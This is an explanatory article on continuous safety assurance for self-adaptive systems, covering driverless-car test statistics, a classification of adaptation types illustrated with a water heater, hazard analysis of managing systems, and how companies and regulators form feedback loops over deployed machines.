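# Continuous safety assurance for self-adaptive systems: how machines, companies and regulators adjust to observed risk

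## Why is one approval before deployment not enough?

Continuous safety assurance means checking a machine's safety for as long as people use it, and changing the machine, the operator's procedures or the law when the observed risk differs from the predicted risk. Traditionally, by contrast, an authority examines a product once and then lets the manufacturer sell it. The practice grew out of research on self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration while it runs. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) extended it to companies and regulators, with driverless cars as the main example.

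In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) retells the findings of the official investigation and mentions no broken part. The car's software classified the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the path it had predicted and started again. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was unavoidable. Uber's engineers had programmed it not to brake in that situation, because false alarms would cause needless emergency stops. They relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the system under test. Investigators named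 the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and Arizona's oversight of testing.

To safety engineers, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to brake for a person in its path. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after engineers have taken all their safety measures. A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a car, that environment is the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, gives an example of an ODD: traffic jams on German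 motorways at up to 60 km/h, including in tunnels and darkness but not in rain or roadworks. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system and can lead to a hazard. For Uber's software, a person walking beside a bicycle was one.

### Faults and insufficient functions

Car makers work with two international standards that cover different causes of hazards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a dead sensor, a flipped bit in memory or a programming mistake. Engineers who apply it take the car's specification as given and look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example of what this leaves out. If nobody has written a requirement that the car adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, engineers applying ISO 26262 will find no malfunction on a potholed road and won't add a safeguard.

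ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but are still not safe enough. Engineers search for triggering conditions and change the design or restrict the ODD when they find one. They then argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough to accept. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on quantifying "rare enough". The standard does require manufacturers to monitor the car after release, so even the existing rules do not rely only on one approval.

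Burton and McDermid think engineers cannot simply search until no triggering conditions remain, because the car and its surroundings form a *complex system*. They define this as a system whose parts interact to produce *emergent* behaviour, which nobody would predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Burton and colleagues give the example of a motorway jam that seems to form spontaneously, even though every driver is behaving normally. Because the definition depends partly on what people know, it raises the question of which gaps in knowledge matter for safety.

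### Three uncertainties and a gap

*Specification uncertainty* is doubt about how much risk is acceptable and whether anyone has fully defined safe behaviour for every situation the car can reasonably be expected to meet. An ambulance approaching from behind is an ordinary situation, but Burton and McDermid reported in 2023 that car makers still lacked specific guidance on the standard response to emergency vehicles.

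*Technical uncertainty* means that how the components perform is not fully predictable. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement that the car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and enough testing will always find violations. Engineers can make violations rarer, but they cannot rule out that the next combination of light, clothing and weather will cause one.

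*Assurance uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety case is complete and valid. For example, a developer might do nearly all its test driving in dry weather, then cite the distance driven as evidence that the car is safe on wet roads. The car may well be safe on wet roads, but distance driven in dry weather is not good evidence of that.

All three stem from the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. On Britain's "smart motorways", for example, operators close a lane by showing a red X, and drivers must then move into another one. Burton and colleagues noticed that the rules regulators were then preparing for automated lane keeping did not cover these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could follow the rules and still drive down a closed lane, which the regulators presumably did not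 intend. Burton and McDermid expect the gap to widen as people hand more decisions to machines, because machines lack the understanding of context that human drivers use to fill in incomplete instructions.

### How far must a car drive?

One response to this uncertainty is to count collisions instead of reasoning about their causes. Suppose an authority will accept one collision per 3.85 million km. How far must the car drive without a collision to show that it meets the target?

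An annex of ISO 21448 contains a formula for this, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out its derivation. Treat collisions as random events with a constant average rate *r* per kilometre, independent of one another. The number of collisions over a distance *d* then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rd). Now assume the car only just reaches the limit, so that *r* is one per 3.85 million km. The tester wants a distance so long that such a car would get through it without a collision at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rd) equal to 0.05 and solving gives

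d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 × 3.85 million km ≈ 11.5 million km.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a car worse than the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, not that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

Good cars often fail the test too. A car twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of covering 11.5 million km without a collision, and a car ten times as safe still fails about one time in four. After a failure, the developer cannot simply extend the test, because repeated extensions would give a bad car extra chances to pass. The developer has to start a new test, after modifying the car if the failure was serious enough. A tester could decide in advance to tolerate one collision, but by the same calculation the car would then have to cover about 18.3 million km.

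Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so showing that a car causes fewer of them takes much more driving. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for driverless cars, cites 275 million miles (about 440 million km) as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 300 km a day, would need a little over a year to reach the collision target and about 40 years to reach the fatality target.

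Large fleets do reach such distances. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports that the mileage of the robotaxi company Waymo in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million (about 34 million km) in 2024, nearly three times the distance in the collision example. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a service on public roads, so the evidence that would ideally justify deployment came largely after deployment had begun. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) accept this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* and propose that the operator expand in steps, using safe operation at one scale to support the decision to move to the next, while holding the risk to an acceptable level.

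### Who sets the target?

The calculation starts from an accepted rate, and statistics cannot supply that. Regulators and engineers draw on several principles:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"): a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.
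- MEM (minimum endogenous mortality): a new technology must not add noticeably to the death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

MEM and GAMAB can give different limits for the same car. Werling and colleagues put MEM at 2 deaths in 10,000 per year and allow a single system one twentieth of that. For someone who uses the system 400 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours. In a separate illustration, they assume that human drivers in motorway jams cause 10 deaths in a billion hours, which would make the GAMAB limit one death per 100 million hours. The choice of principle therefore changes the target by a factor of two and a half, and the test distance changes with it. This comparison is rough, because MEM concerns the risk to one individual and the accident figures are only illustrative.

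### Why old mileage loses its value

The formula is valid only if the collision rate is constant and the test routes cover the situations the car will meet in use. A software update can change that rate. A new menu on the passenger screen should leave the driving record intact, but retraining a neural network can alter the car's behaviour in situations that no engineer meant to touch. *Certified Control* states that changing the code invalidates the accumulated mileage at once, which is too strong for the menu but much closer to the truth for the retrained network. How much of the old record still counts after an update is a judgement, and the safety case has to contain evidence for it. If a developer resets the count with every monthly release, the 100-car fleet never finishes its 11.5 million km.

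A car's surroundings also change, even when its software stays the same. Cities redesign junctions and new kinds of vehicle appear. Burton and colleagues expect human road users to adapt their behaviour to automated vehicles, and Werling and colleagues note that automated cars may themselves alter how often dangerous scenarios occur. A car could therefore pass a sound test and then, once deployed in large numbers, help to make that test out of date. A good average over ten million kilometres can also hide a poor record at one type of junction, and it will mislead once the car meets that junction more often. For these reasons Burton and McDermid regard historical data as an unreliable guide to future risk.

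### Can good design replace distance?

The distance formula ignores what engineers know about the car's design. If they build the car from redundant parts and test those parts, they may need far less data.

Werling and colleagues work through a small example. A car has three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, or lidar) and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A Bayesian estimate, which allows for the possibility that even the perfect sensor will fail some day, puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car as a whole fails only if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, that probability is

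p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car as a sealed box, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a single failure. Knowledge of the design has cut the data requirement by a factor of 100.

This is a simplified illustration, not a measurement on BMW's car, and it rests on three assumptions. The 1,000 encounters must be representative of real ones. Nothing else, such as the brakes or the software that combines the votes, may add uncertainty. The sensors must also fail independently, and the result depends most on this assumption. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a shared cause, perhaps heavy spray against a low sun, blinds two sensors at once. The car would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing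 no such case, so the engineers would probably not discover the problem from their data.

The BMW framework takes shared causes into account. Werling and colleagues warn that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens braking distances, so an analyst who models the two effects separately can underestimate the risk. But measuring how strongly such effects depend on each other requires data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds that redundancy saves less testing when the subsystems' errors are correlated, and treats the data needed to prove that the correlation is low enough as a separate problem. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including redundancy, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

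The design argument probably makes testing feasible for a car with a narrow ODD, when it would otherwise be impossible. But the safety case then depends on assumptions instead of distance driven, and assumptions can fail after release. BMW's own framework includes monitoring the customer fleet, partly because the developers may have overlooked a scenario and partly because conditions may drift from those they modelled.

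### Foreseen and unforeseen events

According to Burton and colleagues, a safe system needs both *robustness*, the ability to cope with foreseen events, and *resilience*, the ability to absorb events that nobody foresaw. A car that slows down in fog is robust because its designers knew that fog shortens a camera's range and planned for it. Their formal definition of resilience requires the system to "remain unchanged", which is slightly confusing because they also say that a resilient system may change its behaviour, or even its purpose, as long as it continues to operate safely. For example, a car that comes upon something its software cannot interpret may abandon the journey and pull over to keep its passengers safe.

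Testing before release mostly builds robustness, because each triggering condition that engineers discover becomes a foreseen event they can design for. Resilience is harder to establish in advance, because engineers can't write tests for events they haven't foreseen. Burton and McDermid use the term *ontological uncertainty* for the extreme case, in which a model entirely omits some relevant aspect of the world and nothing in the model indicates the omission. They argue that only measures outside the system can resolve this uncertainty. For cars, those measures include a separate managing system that monitors the driving software, and people at the company and the regulator who can withdraw a car from a place where it keeps going wrong.

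## What is a self-adaptive system, and which adaptations can be shown safe?

The idea of one system that watches and adjusts another came from the management of large computer networks. In 2001 IBM launched an initiative called *autonomic computing* because companies' computers were becoming too complex for technicians to manage. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM wanted computers that would configure, repair, tune and protect themselves while people set only general policies. Researchers have since applied the idea, under the name *self-adaptive systems*, to web services, sensor networks and robots.

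A bad adjustment to a robot can injure someone, so Diemert and Weber (2022) asked in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* what it means for a self-adaptive system to be safe. They knew of many methods for checking such systems but no earlier work that answered this question.

### The managed system and the managing system

Diemert and Weber start from a definition of self-adaptive systems by the computer scientist Danny Weyns. His *external principle* is that the system can handle changes in its surroundings, in itself and in its goals with little or no human help. His *internal principle* is that engineers build it in two parts. The *managed system* does the job, and the *managing system* is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and changes its configuration.

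A machine can be highly autonomous without meeting this definition. A delivery robot or driverless car that finds its own way is not self-adaptive if it has only one fixed configuration. An adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive, although it decides very little for itself.

Diemert and Weber's running example is a water heater. Water enters a tank at a varying temperature and rate, a heating element warms it to a target set by an operator, and it flows out at the same rate as it enters. A hazard occurs if the outflowing water stays above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The managed system includes a *PID controller*, which calculates the heating power from the current error (the gap between target and actual temperature), the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Three numbers, called gains, set the weight of each. The managing system adjusts the gains so that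 when the operator raises the target, the water reaches it in under 60 seconds.

Many managing systems follow a pattern called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. In the heater it works like this:

1. *Monitor*: record the temperatures and the flow rate, and update the stored description of the heater and its surroundings.
2. *Analyse*: check whether the heater is meeting its goal. If the last rise took 75 seconds, generate alternative sets of gains.
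3. *Plan*: choose the best set and work out the steps for changing over to it.
4. *Execute*: carry out those steps.

The shared knowledge consists of models of the managed system, the environment and the goals, plus working models for tasks such as predicting the effect of a new setting. If the stored inflow temperature is an hour old, the later steps can produce the wrong gains even if they all run as designed.

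### Safe settings and a safe switch

Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe if no configuration that the managing system may apply can lead the managed system into a hazardous state, and if switching between configurations cannot cause a hazard. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) similarly say that software requirements in general must hold before, during and after an adaptation.

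It is easy to forget about the switch. A PID controller's heating power is

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫e dt + K_d · de/dt,

where *e* is the error and the three *K*s are the gains. Suppose the water is steady at its target. The error is then zero, and all the heat comes from the middle term, with an accumulated error of, say, 20 units and K_i equal to 1. If the managing system now raises K_i to 3 and does nothing else, the heating power triples at once. The heater might run safely on either gain from a cold start, yet the switch sends a surge of heat into water that is already hot enough. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the accumulated error by three at the moment of the switch. The safety case then needs evidence that the managing system does so every time.

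### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations by their effect on safety-critical functions and on the safety case. They classify each adaptation separately, so one robot may perform several types of adaptation.

The easiest type to defend is *non-interference* (Type 0), in which the adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. In the heater, an independent cut-off can achieve this. It measures the temperature of the outflow and, if this passes 90 °C, closes a valve and disconnects the power within 2 seconds. The managing system may then set the gains to any value. Developers must argue in the safety case that the cut-off is reliable and that no adaptation can impair it, but they do not have to revise this argument while the heater is in use. A similar argument could work for a delivery robot's voice interface that adjusts to local accents, if it runs on a separate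 computer and network from the software that steers the robot.

Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend the cut-off for a real heater, because one temperature reading is enough to detect the danger and shutting off the water and power is harmless. A cut-off is harder to apply to a car, because detecting that the car is about to hit someone takes much of the same perception as driving, and stopping suddenly on a motorway creates a new hazard. The heater stands in for such systems, where an independent monitor is not feasible or must itself adapt.

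In *static assurance* (Type I), the adaptation does affect safety-critical functions, but engineers define every possible configuration before release and show that each is safe throughout the operational design domain. For example, the heater's engineers might analyse and simulate ten sets of gains. They must then argue that each set is safe, that the managing system can apply only those ten, and that it switches between them safely. The safety case again stays the same while the system is in use. There can even be infinitely many options if the engineers can prove a whole range of gains safe.

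*Constrained assurance* (Type II) also relies on a list of options drawn up in advance, but each option is safe only under certain conditions. The heater starts with cautious gains that are safe for a wide range of inflows. Suppose it is installed in a northern town and collects data for an extended period, until a statistical analysis shows with high confidence that the incoming water is always fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C. The managing system then applies much more aggressive gains suited to such water. It also adds the new restriction on inflow and the supporting data to the safety case, so part of the safety case now changes during use.

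The developers must therefore also show that the conditions hold when the managing system applies a setting. They must then show that the heater stays safe if the conditions later stop holding, or that such a change is acceptably unlikely. For example, the water could overheat if the inflow turns warm while the aggressive gains are active.

Diemert and Weber at first required each constrained adaptation to tighten the restrictions, which would have stopped a heater tuned for winter from returning to its cautious gains in spring. They relaxed this rule in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which lets a system return to an earlier configuration if the conditions for that configuration hold.

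In *dynamic assurance* (Type III), engineers cannot practically list all the configurations in advance, so they cannot show that every one is safe. In this version of the heater, a neural network replaces the PID controller, and the managing system can change the network's weights and even the number and size of its layers. The managing system tests each candidate network in simulated scenarios designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. If a candidate passes, the managing system installs it and adds the results to the safety case. It then tracks a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold. Here the indicator is the time the outflow spends above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the managing system takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller.

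Developers can no longer argue that every configuration is safe. Before release, they argue that:

- the adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available so far;
- the test procedure is suitable despite its limits;
- the managing system will not install a candidate that fails, and switches safely to one that passes;
- it responds when the indicator changes.

Once the heater is in use, the managing system must supply evidence for each network it installs and keep the indicator data up to date. Diemert and Weber take this approach from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who accepts that preparation will be imperfect and relies on close monitoring after deployment.

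The more unsafe networks a managing system tries in simulation, the more likely it is that at least one will pass. Repeated road tests have the same weakness. If each unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A managing system that tries many networks therefore needs a much stricter test than one that tries only a few.

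As a middle course, *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) suggests that engineers verify a "safe envelope" of behaviour before release, and that the running system check that each change stays within it. The heater's engineers could prove a range of gains safe and let the managing system choose freely within it. They would give up any better controller outside that range, but could use a static argument.

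So far, the classification has been validated on only one example, a hypothetical heater. Diemert and Weber call this validation clearly insufficient and admit that there may be other types, or that some of the duties may be too demanding to carry out in practice.

### Does machine learning change the type?

A system that learns does not always need dynamic assurance. If an algorithm learns which of a heater's ten verified settings works best, a poor choice may make the heater slow but cannot make it dangerous. An algorithm that generates new controllers does need dynamic assurance, because nobody has examined its output in advance. Diemert and Weber discuss these two cases, but a less obvious case lies between them. If each of the ten settings is safe only for certain inflows, an algorithm that estimates the inflow wrongly can pick a dangerous one. The developers would then have to justify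 in the safety case how the algorithm chooses, even though it creates no new settings.

Learning during use also brings the risk of *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a learning system to lose old information as it takes in new. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), which is about military uses, warns that poor monitoring can lead to it. A network that adapts to months of cold water might get worse at handling warm water, so its test suite should keep the warm-water scenarios even if none has occurred since autumn. The paper proposes an architecture that combines monitoring, retraining in use and repeated recertification, and reports experiments on the monitoring and the retraining.

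### Finding hazards in the managing system

The managing system is complicated software and can itself fail. In a 2023 paper, Diemert and Weber found that most earlier hazard analyses looked for broken components in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would carry out adaptations correctly. One exception was ENTRUST, a method that verifies models of both systems and builds part of the safety case at runtime.

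Diemert and Weber adapted *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component has broken. In STPA, an analyst first identifies the losses and hazards, then draws the system as a set of control loops. For each command in those loops, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command might come about.

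Their version adds a template of a MAPE-K system for analysts to start from. In the template, the monitor, analyser, planner and executor are all controllers that can issue unsafe commands. *Probes* carry measurements to the managing system, *effectors* apply its changes, and the knowledge store holds a model of the world that may be wrong. Analysts also classify each adaptation, because the type determines what they should look for:

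- With non-interference, a probe might request measurements so often that a safety-critical task runs out of processor time.
- With static assurance, corrupted data might add an unverified setting to the approved list.
- With constrained assurance, late or missing data might lead the managing system to apply a setting outside its safe conditions.
- With dynamic assurance, the fail-safe command might come late or not at all.

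Diemert and Weber tried the method on their heater and on two examples that researchers in the field often use. DeltaIoT is a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, and UNDERSEA is an unmanned underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensors.

| System | Type of adaptation | Hazards | Unsafe commands | Scenarios | Safety measures proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
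| Water heater | Constrained | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT | Dynamic | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA | Dynamic | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one DeltaIoT scenario, radio interference prevents some sensors from transmitting. The stored goals conflict, so the planner finds no configuration that satisfies them all and issues no plan. The network stays unchanged, an incident occurs and the security staff never learn of it. An analyst who looked only for broken components could easily miss this failure.

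Diemert and Weber showed that the method can be applied and produces plausible scenarios. They did not compare it with ordinary STPA, so we cannot tell from their results whether it finds more hazards. They also did not test whether different analysts would reach similar results. Because the possible combinations were too numerous to list, they recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe command, so the totals are a poor measure of how dangerous each system is.

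### Why would the managing system know better?

Burton and McDermid raise a more basic objection. If engineers can specify the conditions that call for an adaptation, they could design the managed system to handle those conditions without a managing system. Otherwise, it is unclear how the managing system would recognise those conditions.

They argue that the managing system must use a fundamentally different model from the managed system, so that it can detect things the managed system cannot. For example, the managed system might be designed to be as useful as possible, while the managing system restricts its functions whenever the risk becomes too high. The heater's cut-off needs only a thermometer and a limit, not a model of how water heats up, so it works whatever causes the overheating.

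Burton and McDermid are less hopeful about systems as complex as cars, because of the semantic gap. Engineers who have misunderstood what safe driving requires may well build that misunderstanding into both systems. Machine learning might produce a sufficiently different model, but Burton and McDermid present this as a topic for research.

### Where do today's cars fit?

A speech recogniser that adjusts to a driver's accent counts as non-interference if the manufacturer can show that it is separate from the driving functions. A brake controller that switches between factory settings for dry and wet roads falls under static assurance if every setting is safe on every road. If the dry setting is dangerous in the wet, the controller needs constrained assurance, and the developers must show that the car can distinguish wet roads from dry ones. The BMW motorway system described earlier raises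 a similar problem, because its makers do not intend it to drive in rain, which can start at any moment. A robotaxi that learned in training but whose neural networks stay fixed between software releases does not adapt its driving in this sense.

Existing guidance for road vehicles leaves little room for dynamic assurance. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which governments agree on international vehicle rules. Its *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that AI software updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. The document is only guidance, and "significantly" allows some minor changes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers retraining under the same heading as revalidation,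 reapproval and redeployment, which suggests a sequence of reviewed releases.

Industry and motoring groups have taken a similar view. FIA (2021), the international motoring federation, wanted no self-learning functions in operation. When UN experts discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the representative of the carmakers' association OICA agreed with the paper on online learning and said that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval also needs approval. A year later, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for describing the good practice of building, testing and freezing software before deploying it.

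This caution partly reflects a shortage of ways to assess learning on the road, and is not a finding that such learning is dangerous. The British representative at UNECE pointed out that several vehicle regulations require a functional safety assessment, although UNECE has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds a similar gap in AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS supports monitoring after deployment but does not fully address learning or adaptation during use.

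The right amount of self-adaptation also depends on whether a driver is supervising. Burton and McDermid warn that a lane-keeping system that changes its own behaviour may confuse the driver who is supposed to correct it. A car with no driver may need more self-adaptation, because nobody is there to step in.

In practice, a fleet mostly adapts to experience through software updates. The company collects driving data, retrains the software, tests it and sends a reviewed version to the cars. The fleet is not self-adaptive by Weyns's external principle, because engineers decide on and approve each change. Each update is better understood as a new design, and people revise the safety case before any customer's car runs the software.

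The label fits better if the company counts as part of the system. The cars are then the managed system, and the engineers, test facilities and release process are the managing system. All four MAPE-K steps are present, but people do most of the analysing and planning. This stretches Weyns's definition, which allows only minimal human intervention. However, Diemert and Weber's template allows human controllers above the managing system, and Burton and McDermid similarly extend the loop to companies and regulators. Updates reviewed by people are also slower than automatic adaptation. If a company releases software once a month, its cars may repeat a newly discovered mistake for weeks unless it restricts the service.

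### Three open problems

Burton and McDermid name three problems that researchers have yet to solve: perpetual assurance, compositional assurance and the choice of observation points.

*Perpetual assurance* means producing evidence throughout a system's life that it still meets its requirements, even as the system and its surroundings change. Weyns and colleagues set out ten requirements for it. The hardest may be timing, because the safety case must be updated before the system does anything that the previous version of the case did not cover. The extra checks must also not slow the system down, people must be able to audit the results, and the tools that produce the evidence must themselves be backed by evidence.

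Thorough verification is usually too slow to repeat after every change. One remedy is for engineers to derive a formula before release and let the running system fill in the measured values. Suppose that each time the heater's cut-off tries to close its valve, it succeeds with probability *c*, jams permanently with probability *j*, and otherwise tries again. The probability that the valve eventually closes is

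c + (1 − c − j)c + (1 − c − j)²c + … = c / (c + j).

With *c* = 0.9 and *j* = 0.001, the valve fails to close about once in 900 emergencies. If later measurements put *j* at 0.01, the same formula gives one failure in 91, and the heater can calculate this with a single division. The example ignores the two-second limit. Weyns and colleagues note that this approach works best when the system's structure stays the same, because a new structure may need a new formula. A more flexible alternative is to simulate many runs and estimate the probability from the results, which gives up some accuracy for speed.

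*Compositional assurance* means checking a change without revalidating the whole system. Engineers prove that each component works correctly if its neighbours meet certain assumptions, and after a change they recheck only the components it affects. They can replace the heater's controller without repeating the proof for the cut-off if that proof holds for any controller. But if the proof assumes that the water never warms by more than 5 °C per second, a more powerful controller could invalidate it. The method can fail when a proof depends on an assumption that nobody wrote down, and emergent behaviour in a complex system makes such omissions more likely.

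The third problem is choosing *observation points*, the places where people or machines should take measurements to discover that the assurance process has failed. Suppose the heater's outflow sensor drifts until it reads 6 °C too low. Water at 91 °C then registers as 85 °C, just below the level at which the safety performance indicator starts counting. The indicator stays at zero while the water is hazardously hot, and only a measurement independent of that sensor would reveal the problem.

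The best place to measure also depends on the question. One example from Cheng and colleagues is *settling time*, the time from detecting that an adaptation is needed to reaching the desired state. Engineers have to measure it on the managed system, because the managing system may finish its steps long before the water reaches the right temperature. Burton and McDermid add that monitoring can detect unsafe behaviour but is unlikely to detect safe, useful behaviour that engineers left out because they could not assure it. For example, an alarm on the heater would not show its engineers that a controller they rejected for lack of proof was a good one.

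## How does the same feedback loop apply to companies and regulators?

Engineers can build their own misunderstandings into a managing system, so it should not be the only check on a machine. Burton and McDermid therefore add two more feedback loops. The company that makes or runs the machine watches how it performs and adjusts the company's operating procedures and *safety management system*, the processes and responsibilities it uses to find and control risk. The regulator watches the companies and adjusts the rules. Burton and McDermid call the work at the three levels *dynamic safety management*, *continuous assurance* and *continuous regulation*.

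### Three loops and three questions

Both outer loops resemble the water heater's MAPE-K loop, except that people do most of the work. Burton and McDermid ask the same questions at every level:

1. What must people or machines observe in order to notice a new risk, preferably before it causes harm?
2. How can they tell a real change in safety from a passing effect that will correct itself?
3. What evidence-based model should they use to interpret the observations and choose a response?

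| | Technical system | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The managing system, or a human supervisor such as a safety driver | Safety managers and engineers at the manufacturer or operator | A public authority, working with standards bodies |
| What they observe | The state of the machine and its surroundings | Changes in the environment, interventions by people and by the managing system, the health of components, the validity of the safety case | Accidents and near misses, actual against predicted risk, fleet-wide totals of interventions and updates, public perception of risk |
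| Model they use | A model of current risk that differs from the managed system's own model | The safety case and its assumptions | A model of how rules affect risk (still a research topic in 2023) |
| What they can change | Speed, available functions, configuration | Tests, software, maintenance, the operational design domain (ODD), the safety case | Conditions of approval, technical rules, standards |
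| Rough speed | Fractions of a second to minutes | Hours to months | Weeks to years |

Burton and McDermid give no speeds, so those in the table are rough estimates for a fleet of driverless cars.

A managing system keeps the machine safe from moment to moment, while the company uses its feedback loop to look for flaws in the argument that the machine is safe. Suppose engineers argued that their car copes well enough with electric scooters because scooters make up fewer than one in 200 road users. If the true share rises to one in 20, the argument no longer holds, even if no car has hit a scooter. Burton and McDermid want engineers to write such limits into the safety case, along with the events that should trigger a review. They also point out that the company makes some of its observations through the machine. For example, a car that often fails to detect scooters will also undercount them.

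Regulators learn a lot from accidents, but only after someone has been hurt. Burton and McDermid suggest that companies also report totals for the whole fleet, such as how often human operators intervened and how often engineers had to change the safety case. They admit that early signs of danger are harder to define at this level. For example, more frequent software updates could mean that a company keeps finding problems, or that it has become quicker at fixing them.

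Regulators also need a way to predict what a new rule will do before they impose it. Burton and McDermid leave this to future research, but they see promise in *regulatory sandboxes*, in which authorities try out rules alongside pilot projects.

### Where the model comes from

The idea of several levels comes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) described a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, companies, managers and staff down to the hazardous work. Laws, policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, and incident reports and accident analyses pass back up.

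Rasmussen argued that risk management at all these levels is a control task, and he contrasted two ways of doing it. In *open-loop* control, managers draw up a plan from last year's results and correct departures from it, which works only for disturbances they have predicted. In *closed-loop* control, they keep measuring the actual situation and respond to it. Rasmussen wrote that "[n]o control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so the quality of these measurements limits how well managers can control risk.

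He also saw that the levels move at different speeds. Technology was changing faster than management, and law was changing more slowly still. Regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules. A company that releases software every month would release 72 to 120 versions in that time. One response is to set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, as in the American law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised deadly hazards. People who know the work then make the detailed decisions. But the public worried that such rules were hard to enforce, and governments typically also required each company to document how it complied.

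Rasmussen also described how safe organisations become unsafe. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules were each trying to work efficiently, and none could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that pressure to save money and effort moves organisations towards the limits of safe operation. Backup safeguards can make this harder to notice, because neglecting one has no visible effect while the others still work. A company therefore has to monitor its safeguards as well as its machines, and Burton and McDermid say its observations should include how effective its safety management system is.

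Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method Diemert and Weber adapted, described a control loop more exactly. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the current form of her description. A *controller*, either a person or software, issues commands based on a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the state of whatever it controls. Feedback keeps those beliefs up to date. The description fits a regulator as well as a thermostat. If an authority believes that a fleet runs the software it approved in March, but the company has since replaced that software three times, the authority is making decisions from an outdated process model.

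Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Burton and McDermid keep numerical targets, such as one hazardous event in ten million hours, but want other measures alongside them.

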